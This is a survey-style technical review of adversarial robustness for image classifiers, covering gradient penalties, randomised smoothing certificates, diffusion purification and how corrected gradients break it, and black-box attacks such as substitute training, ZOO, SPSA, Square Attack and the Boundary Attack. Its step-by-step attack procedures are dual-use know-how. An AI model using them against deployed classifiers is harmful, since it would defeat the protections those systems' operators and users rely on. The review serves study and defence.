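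Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU, and the penalty still made them considerably more robust. Their use of finite differences may have helped, because these compare the loss at two points and so can include the effect of units that switch on or off between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could crash even in smooth networks unless they used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and began with a very low learning rate.

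Smooth activations help other methods too. Qin and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), because their penalty assumes a smooth loss. In their adversarial training tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 49.79% with softplus and 46.89% with ReLU. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images gradually declines as adversarial training continues.

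The penalised ImageNet network still showed a mild form of the problem in the sin² example. Its gradients and curvature were almost the same as those of the adversarially trained network at the original images, but rose faster along the path to an adversarial example. This probably explains why the two networks were nearly equal at ε = 1/255 and 4.5 points apart at 4/255. A short further round of training started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at adversarial examples instead of clean images. It gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone.

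Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that does not depend on the size of the gradient. They had noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate along the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. They therefore trained a network so that the gradient of a likely label's score matched the edges in the picture, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The direction of the gradient evidently matters too, although controlling its size works better.

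### Work from 2026

Recent research mostly looks for ways to get the same flatness with less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies attribution maps, which use input gradients to show which pixels influenced a decision. Small changes to the image can distort these maps. The paper describes explicit penalties on the gradients as computationally demanding and favours indirect methods. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function is one option for older networks, but vision transformers already use smooth functions, so they would gain little from the change.

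*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains a network to be less sensitive without computing the input gradient. It uses the pattern of active units at the clean image to find the directions to which the network responds most strongly, then trains the network to respond less to them. Adversarial examples made for other networks fooled the trained network much less often than examples made for it directly, which suggests that the method does not merely hide the gradient from attackers. But the method works only against small ℓ2 changes, because a larger change switches many units on or off, and the directions computed at the clean image no longer describe how the network responds.

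## Averaging predictions over noise, with and without a guarantee

A Lipschitz limit protects every input, but limits computed layer by layer are usually too loose to be useful. Randomised smoothing gives a tighter limit without requiring any knowledge of the network's internals. It makes many copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Random Self-Ensemble also combines several noisy runs, but only randomised smoothing comes with a proof of how far an attacker could shift the result.

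### How noise limits the slope

Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. The noise is an independent normal number with standard deviation σ for each input value. The share of noisy copies that get label c is

p_c(x) = Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ]

and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest share.

A slight change to a single pixel can flip the base classifier's label, but it only slightly changes the share of noisy copies that receive each label. Moving x shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by the same amount, and for a small move the old and new distributions overlap almost completely. With σ = 0.5 and a move of ℓ2 length 0.1, they overlap by 92%, so no label's share can change by more than eight percentage points.

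Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit by asking which base classifier would lose votes fastest. Suppose the winning label has a share p at x, and the attacker moves x by a distance s in some direction. The loss is greatest if all the wrong answers lie as far as possible in that direction, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Along this one direction, the noise is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. A share of p therefore puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the boundary is closer by s and the share is

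Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

Every other base classifier keeps at least this share. It stays above one half, which is enough to win, as long as s is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5 and p is at least 0.9, then R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of length 0.3 would leave the label with at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

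The formula also limits the slope of each share to about 0.4/σ, however steep the base classifier is. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.8 per unit of ℓ2 distance.

Like a Lipschitz guarantee, the certificate covers every change to the input shorter than R, however the attacker finds it. Masked gradients can't inflate the certificate, because it depends only on counts of the base classifier's predictions.

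Cohen and colleagues also proved that, in the two-label case, σ and p alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the base classifier's boundary may be flat. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its decisions, and R is exactly the distance to the boundary. Smoothing makes other classifiers more robust by averaging away wrong-label regions that extend close to the input.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the example. But the attacker's change points in one direction, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

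### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

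The second step needs new copies because a label may have won the first vote partly by luck. If 90% of the copies get the winning label and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.61 with 10,000 and 0.63 with 100,000. It would be 0.64 if p were known exactly.

Extra samples matter most for large radii. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/n). This caps the radius at about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

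The certificate means the smoothed label is the same throughout the radius, but the label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. In use, the defender may receive an image that an attacker has changed. If the certified radius around that image is larger than the attacker's change, the original image would have had the same label.

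Simply predicting a label takes fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Although the guarantee protects against wrong answers, an attacker can still cause more abstentions by moving an image close to the edge of its certified region, where the votes are nearly tied.

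### From PixelDP to diffusion models

The first version of the method came from differential privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced PixelDP, which applies the privacy inequality to the pixels of one image. Adding noise limits how much a small change to the image can alter each label's probability, so if the leading label is far enough ahead, no such change can put another label above it. This guarantee is valid but loose. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, PixelDP's formula certifies a radius of only about 0.20, less than a third of the 0.64 that Cohen and colleagues proved.

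As with Random Self-Ensemble, the base classifier has to be trained with the noise, so Cohen and colleagues added it to the training images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) also used adversarial training, on examples found by attacking the smoothed classifier. This increases certified accuracy by giving the correct label a larger share of the votes, and the proof stays the same.

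Another approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Early versions used denoisers trained for the purpose and did worse than networks trained on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. These models generate pictures by gradually removing noise, and their training includes many noise levels. At step t, the model expects an image of the form

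√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z

where z is standard normal noise and α_t is a known constant. The defender picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and asks the model for its best estimate of the clean image.

Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser only once per copy, although generating a picture from scratch takes many steps. Each further step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original, and the denoiser may then add details that belong to a different label. A single step was more accurate and took hundreds of times less computation.

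The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.5 | ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16 (33) | – | – |
| Training on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues | 49 (67) | 29 (57) | 12 (44) |
| Adversarially trained smoothed classifier | 56 (65) | 37 (54) | 20 (40) |
| Purpose-built denoiser | 33 (60) | 6 (38) | – |
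| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 (82.8) | 38.1 (77.1) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| Diffusion denoiser with adversarial noise in training | 74 (79) | 56 (79) | 29 (68) |

Carlini and colleagues used larger networks and more training data than the earlier methods, so the denoiser doesn't account for all of the improvement at 0.5. At 3.0, their method did worse than adversarially trained smoothing.

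The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They traced the weakness at large radii to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is z and the estimate is ẑ, the classifier receives

x + σ(z − ẑ)

so the same error does more damage when σ is large. They searched for noise that would lead the denoiser and classifier to a wrong label, then trained the classifier on the results. In their own comparison, training on ordinary random noise gave 68%, 49% and 22% at the three radii, between six and seven points less than their method. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of between four and five points.

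Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to replace the separate denoiser and classifier. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with different amounts of noise, then learns the labels. They report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues' method achieved, with about 85 times less computation.

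### What the guarantee costs

Certification is slow because it needs so many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. For one kind of noise on CIFAR-10, its reported certified accuracy falls only from 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3.0, while an older method's falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. However, the approximation brings back the problem of the straight-line estimate. Unless its error has a proven limit, the certificate applies to the approximation and may not hold for the network.

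The guarantee is never absolute. *LipNeXt* (2026), which works on deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. But the chance can be reduced with the same number of samples if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. In the earlier example, with 90% of 100,000 votes, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only shortens the radius from 0.632 to 0.628.

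Lost accuracy is a bigger problem. The image classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on clean images without smoothing. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% in the version for the smallest radius and 60.0% in the version for the largest. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image.

No single noise level suits every image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose one for each image, but an attacker might then be able to change the choice. They proved that the certificate still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier chooses the noise level and certifies that this choice is constant within a radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was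 16–20% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that vary the noise, and prediction took 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 guarantee that is of little use against the usual ℓ∞ attacks on large images. Changing d values by up to ε each can produce a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness level. Covering the usual ε = 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, that radius requires noise with σ = 1.6, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

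Other kinds of noise don't solve this. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to d·ε² for 99% of the pixels. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49, so the minimum standard deviation becomes seven times larger. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d among methods that add independent noise from the same distribution to every pixel. These results apply to certificates that use only the base classifier's votes, so a method that also uses its structure might do better.

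The effect of image size on ℓ2 certificates is less clear. Cohen and colleagues argued that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) cites a less encouraging theoretical result from 2021, that the certified radius must shrink in proportion to σ/√d to keep accuracy the same.

### Diffusion purification

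Diffusion purification, like the method of Carlini and colleagues, adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. But it usually removes the noise in many small steps, and it classifies one cleaned copy instead of taking a vote. Its designers expected the noise to drown out the attacker's change and the denoiser to return a natural-looking image without it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, the reported robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known version, was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

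A single run can't provide a certificate because it doesn't show what share of runs would give the same label. The proof by Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier to be random, so a defender could certify DiffPure by purifying and classifying thousands of noisy copies of an input, although the guarantee would cover only small ℓ2 changes. DensePure similarly uses many denoising steps and a vote, and Lei and colleagues found that certifying one ImageNet image with it took 52 minutes.

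Some purifiers also use the original input to guide each denoising step, which helps preserve the image's content. The attacker's change then reaches the denoiser without added noise, so the proof no longer applies. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses differential privacy to account for this guidance and get a certificate. It found that more denoising steps made the predictions more variable. Voting over five runs increased certified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy.

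### Why the attacker's gradient goes wrong

Without a certificate, the evidence that purification works depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it, and gradients through the purifier are unusually hard to compute. The purifier runs a large neural network, the denoiser, many times in sequence. Backpropagation normally needs the intermediate values from every run, and storing them takes more memory than most graphics cards have.

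Many evaluations therefore used approximations. Researchers usually apply BPDA here by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showing that this method tends to overestimate robustness. The 2025 paper recommends a surrogate that imitates the denoising process in fewer steps, which an attacker can differentiate directly. The 2023 paper also noted that most defences still treated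 BPDA as the strongest white-box attack.

Checkpointing can give the exact gradient. It stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the other values when backpropagation needs them. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in the existing implementations:

- They averaged too few noise draws. Standard attack software purified the copies one at a time, which made larger numbers impractical. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel and used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
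- Rounding could make the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones, so the gradient belonged to a slightly different calculation.
- The recomputation could use different random numbers. This hardly affects DiffPure, where the added noise drops out of the derivative, but it can mislead attacks on guided purifiers.
- They left out the path through the guidance. The guidance is often a gradient itself, so the attack needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep unless asked.

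The last mistake matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the attack's gradient computation leaves out the guidance, the gradient contains no information about the input. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 25.78% for a majority vote over 128 runs. When a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker, robust accuracy was 2.73%.

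### Robustness with corrected gradients

The result also depends on how many times each adversarial example is tested. Earlier evaluations often purified the final adversarial example once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, so they counted an attack as successful if any of ten runs gave a wrong label.

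To measure the effect of the gradients alone, Kassis and colleagues first kept the single-run test. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 48.05%, down from 62.11% in an earlier result. They then used ten runs per image, and the table gives percentages for this test on 256 images with a large convolutional classifier. GDMP is a guided purifier. The second column is from Wang and colleagues, who used PGD, and the others are from Kassis and colleagues, who used AutoAttack.

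| Defence | All ten runs correct, earlier gradients | All ten runs correct, corrected gradients | Majority correct, BPDA | Majority correct, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91 | 17.19 | 72.27 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | 31.05 | 7.03 | 53.52 | 16.80 |

Without an attack, DiffPure got all ten runs right on 89% of images, so requiring all ten to be right explains only a small part of the fall to 17%. Under a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was almost twice as high against BPDA as against an attack using the corrected gradients. The corrected gradients left it at 39%, well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network but below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training in 2017 under a different attack. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, majority-vote accuracy was about 30–33% across three combinations of purifier and classifier.

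Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to the denoiser being a neural network itself. An attacker with accurate gradients can find changes that make the denoiser produce features of the wrong label, so it doesn't reliably return a natural image with the right label. They also present a theorem, but it treats the denoiser's weights as if they depended on the input, when in practice they are fixed. The theorem mostly restates what it means to differentiate through the whole purifier, so the measurements are better evidence.

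Other studies suggest that purification often fails to remove the attacker's change. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers in advance and concluded that purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid the directions an attack would exploit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original response and more often smooth different changes into similar ones. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding and removing more noise helped the defence up to a point, partly because gradients were easier to compute through short processes. That part of the benefit would disappear once attackers could differentiate the longer processes correctly.

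Researchers agree less about whether purification needs specially designed attacks. *DiffAttack* added a loss at every denoising step. Wang and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all the runs can misdirect the attack, so they concentrated on the runs that were easiest to fool. When Kassis and colleagues repeated both attacks with corrected gradients, neither was clearly better than ordinary AutoAttack. Against DiffPure, Wang and colleagues' attack fooled the majority vote on three more images out of 256 than AutoAttack did. Against GDMP it did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with AutoAttack's 16.80%.

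Kassis and colleagues also built an attack from smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well than it hides pixel-by-pixel changes. The attack reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% for both purifiers on both datasets. These results aren't comparable with those at ε = 8/255, because the attack limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure had 0.78% accuracy under the same attack.

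### Later tests and new purifiers

*Keep It Real* (2025) independently attacked a diffusion purifier. An approximate gradient gave no useful signal and left accuracy at 69%. The full gradient reduced average accuracy over the later steps of the attack to 28.1%, or about 20% after allowing for the classifier's errors on clean images. The successful attack took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

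Defenders have mostly responded with new purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposed training the diffusion model on adversarial changes so that it learns to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier remained substantially more robust under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, while a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising both fell to 0.0%. The certified method also uses one-step denoising, but this result doesn't contradict its certificate, which requires a vote over many copies and covers only changes within the certified radius.

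*PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids random numbers that the attacker doesn't know and reports 69.08% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier result. The 69.08% figure comes from BPDA with 20 steps. The paper also tests more steps, but these can't correct a gradient that consistently points the wrong way. An attack that differentiates the purifier exactly would be a better test, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes how to run one with less memory.

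Even with exact gradients, an attack that stops too early can overestimate a defence's robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, and differentiated exactly through every denoising step. When it continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the shorter attack had clearly overestimated the second purifier's robustness. To check for gradient masking, the paper also increased the perturbation size to 128/255 on ten pages, and accuracy fell to 30% and 35%. If the attacker can change the whole picture, 128/255 is effectively no limit, so the remaining accuracy is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs that an attack is missing adversarial examples.

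## Attacks through another model or through the outputs alone

An attacker who can't compute a useful gradient through a purifier or a rounding step can instead use the gradient of a similar model, or submit many inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. These attacks can still work because whether a changed image fools a network depends only on the label the network gives it, which hiding the gradient doesn't change.

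### Training a substitute

Papernot and colleagues designed a transfer attack for someone who sees only the labels that a remote classifier returns. The attacker trains a substitute for the target:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the recorded label, and add the new image x + 0.1 · sign(gradient) to the collection.
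5. Go back to step 2 with the larger collection.

The collection doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest and the target's labels are most informative. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new images instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tested the attack on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted on its own servers. They knew nothing about its design or weights. Their substitute was 81% accurate on clean digits, compared with 95% for the target. Even so, the target misclassified 84% of the FGSM examples built on the substitute at ε = 0.3. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was 79%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of such examples after only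 800 queries. (These rates include the 5–8% of digits that the classifiers got wrong anyway.)

A substitute can be useful even if its gradient is only roughly right. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, every partial derivative has size 0.01 and FGSM can raise the loss by 0.96. If the substitute's gradient has the right sign for 60% of the values, FGSM on the substitute raises the target's loss by 20% of that (60% minus 40%), or 0.19. A random change of the same size would typically raise it by only 0.017. The substitute can also be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could work as substitutes for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

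Hiding the target's gradient doesn't affect the substitute model, because the attacker trains it in the ordinary way. Defensive distillation had blocked FGSM for reasons that Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain. But Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM examples built on a substitute fooled distilled digit classifiers at all three temperatures they tried, from 5 to 100.

A transfer attack may fail only because the substitute was too different from the target. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) examined a denoiser that had won a 2017 competition for defences. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 when the attacker built the examples using the classifier alone, but PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

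### One-step adversarial training and transferred examples

Transferred examples can also show that a network has learned to mask its gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied Inception v3, an ImageNet network, after adversarial training with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at ε = 16/256.

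| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, transferred from another network | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The trained network seemed almost immune to the one-step attack on its own gradient, but examples made with another network caused more errors. Training still helped, because these transferred examples fooled the ordinary network more often.

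Adding a random first step did more to expose the masking. The attacker changes each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then uses the other half of the allowed change for a gradient step from the new point. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It was also more effective than two ordinary gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

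The network's input gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat around the training images. Instead, it curved so sharply near each image that the gradient pointed the wrong way. Researchers later called the extreme form of this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by changing the shape of its own loss. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error rate across their transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. White-box attacks that took several steps, or started with a random step, remained about as effective as before. The method is therefore useful mainly when the attacker can't get the weights.

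### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a probability for each label, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss without a substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each entry of the input gradient as

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ) ] / (2h)

where f is the attacker's loss, eᵢ is a change of one unit to the i-th input value alone, and h = 0.0001. This takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for one full gradient of a 299 × 299 colour image.

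ZOO saves queries by updating only 128 values at a time. On large images it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit. With 1,500 updates, or about 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of images, though its changes were about three times as large as those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Getting the network to label a difficult picture of a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, ZOO fooled the target on every image, while Carlini–Wagner examples transferred from a substitute model fooled it on only 25%.

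Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used, changes all the input values at once. The attacker draws a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1 and computes

ĝ = v · [ f(x + hv) − f(x − hv) ] / (2h)

If the loss is nearly linear, the fraction is about g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_dv_d. Multiplying it by vᵢ gives gᵢ plus many terms with random signs, which averaging shrinks. In the CIFAR-10 example, the unwanted terms in one estimate have a standard deviation of about 0.55, compared with a true value of 0.01. Averaging 8,192 estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.006, which is enough to get about 95% of the signs right.

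*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 steps to check an adversarially trained network for gradient masking. If each estimate takes two queries, that is about 655,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. PGD, which uses the network's own gradient, was therefore the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are not masked.

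The distance h determines whether these estimates can get past a masked gradient. If a defence rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1, a change of 0.0001 almost never alters the output, so the estimated slope is almost always zero. A small h also fails on the rippled loss from earlier, 2x + 0.01 · sin(1000x). With h = 0.0001, the estimate has the wrong sign at 44% of points, like the exact derivative. With h = 0.01, it is always between 1.46 and 2.54, close to the underlying slope of 2.

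Eustratiadis and colleagues improved ZOO by averaging over nearby points, as they had done with PGD. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 62.1% to 54.3% for PNI and from 70.2% to 64.5% for k-winners-take-all, which has no randomness. The improved ZOO was still much weaker than their white-box attack.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack defences without a useful derivative. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy against transferred examples but 0% against SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% against transferred FGSM examples to 10% against SPSA. An adversarially trained network, however, kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. The adversarially trained network had fewer adversarial examples, whereas JPEG compression and PixelDefend had only made theirs harder to find.

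### Searching without a gradient

An attacker with access to the scores can also try random changes and keep the ones that work. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient with changes designed for image classifiers. For an ℓ∞ limit, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by ε or −ε at random.
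2. Choose a square at a random position, and for each colour choose ε or −ε at random for the whole square.
3. Apply this change and query the target.
4. Keep the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the best wrong label. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller as the search goes on.

On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks because the networks' filters respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every tested ImageNet image that the network had classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square. For the VGG-16 network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

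Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so inaccurate gradients can't mislead it. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 changes of size 2.5 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 69.2% from one starting point and to 36.0% from 100, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Against ℓ∞ changes at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 88.25% under Square Attack and 88.13% under the best white-box attack.

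### Following the boundary with labels alone

Many services return only a label, which rules out ZOO, SPSA and Square Attack in these forms. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and gradually makes it more like the original. At each step, the attacker takes a short random step sideways and then a small step towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the target still misclassifies it, and otherwise tries another direction. The step sizes adapt to how often the moves succeed.

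The attack moves along the edge of the region where the target model is wrong. It finds changes about as small as those from gradient attacks, but commonly needs tens of thousands of queries or more for a single photograph, because each output reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on. Large logits and vanishing gradients don't affect the attack, so it was able to expose the fragile networks that DP-SGD had produced.

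Later attacks use fewer queries. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes several that don't rely on random walks. Some compare two directions by using a binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in each. Locating the boundary to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids the binary search by testing both directions at the same approximate distance. If only one of them fools the target, that direction is better, and the comparison takes two queries instead of about 20.

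### Adding noise to the answers

Score-based attacks rely on small differences between the model's outputs, so a defender can try to hide these differences with noise. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added a little fresh noise to every input and reported that this neutralised most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 and the attacker compares two inputs 0.01 apart. The true outputs differ by 0.01, but each answer also contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.014, and dividing by the distance gives a slope estimate of 1 with an error of about 1.4. The estimate has the wrong sign 24% of the time. Averaging 200 such estimates cuts the error to 0.1 but takes 400 queries instead of two.

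The attacker can often avoid most of those queries by comparing inputs that are further apart. At a distance of 0.1, one pair of queries gives an error of 0.14 if the loss is nearly straight over that distance. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argued that earlier work had overestimated the protection from small noise by ignoring this option. When the defender's noise and the attacker's probes both had size 0.01, an attack that estimates gradients from random probes almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, increasing the distance from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the same attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%, because the estimates became less accurate.

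The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. In the CIFAR-10 example with partial derivatives of 0.01, a random probe of size 0.001 typically changes the loss by about 0.00055. If the defender adds noise of 0.02 to every input value, the difference between two answers contains noise of about 0.016, which is 28 times the change caused by the probe. The attacker has to average about 800 pairs of queries just to reduce the noise to the size of that change. Qin and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries in which the dominant term also grows with the square of this ratio.

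They also argued that averaging has a limited effect, because their upper bound on the attacker's error doesn't shrink to zero however many answers the attacker averages. But an upper bound can't show that an attack must fail, since the actual error may be smaller. Averaging removes the randomness and leaves the loss averaged over noisy copies of the input, which an attacker can still optimise.

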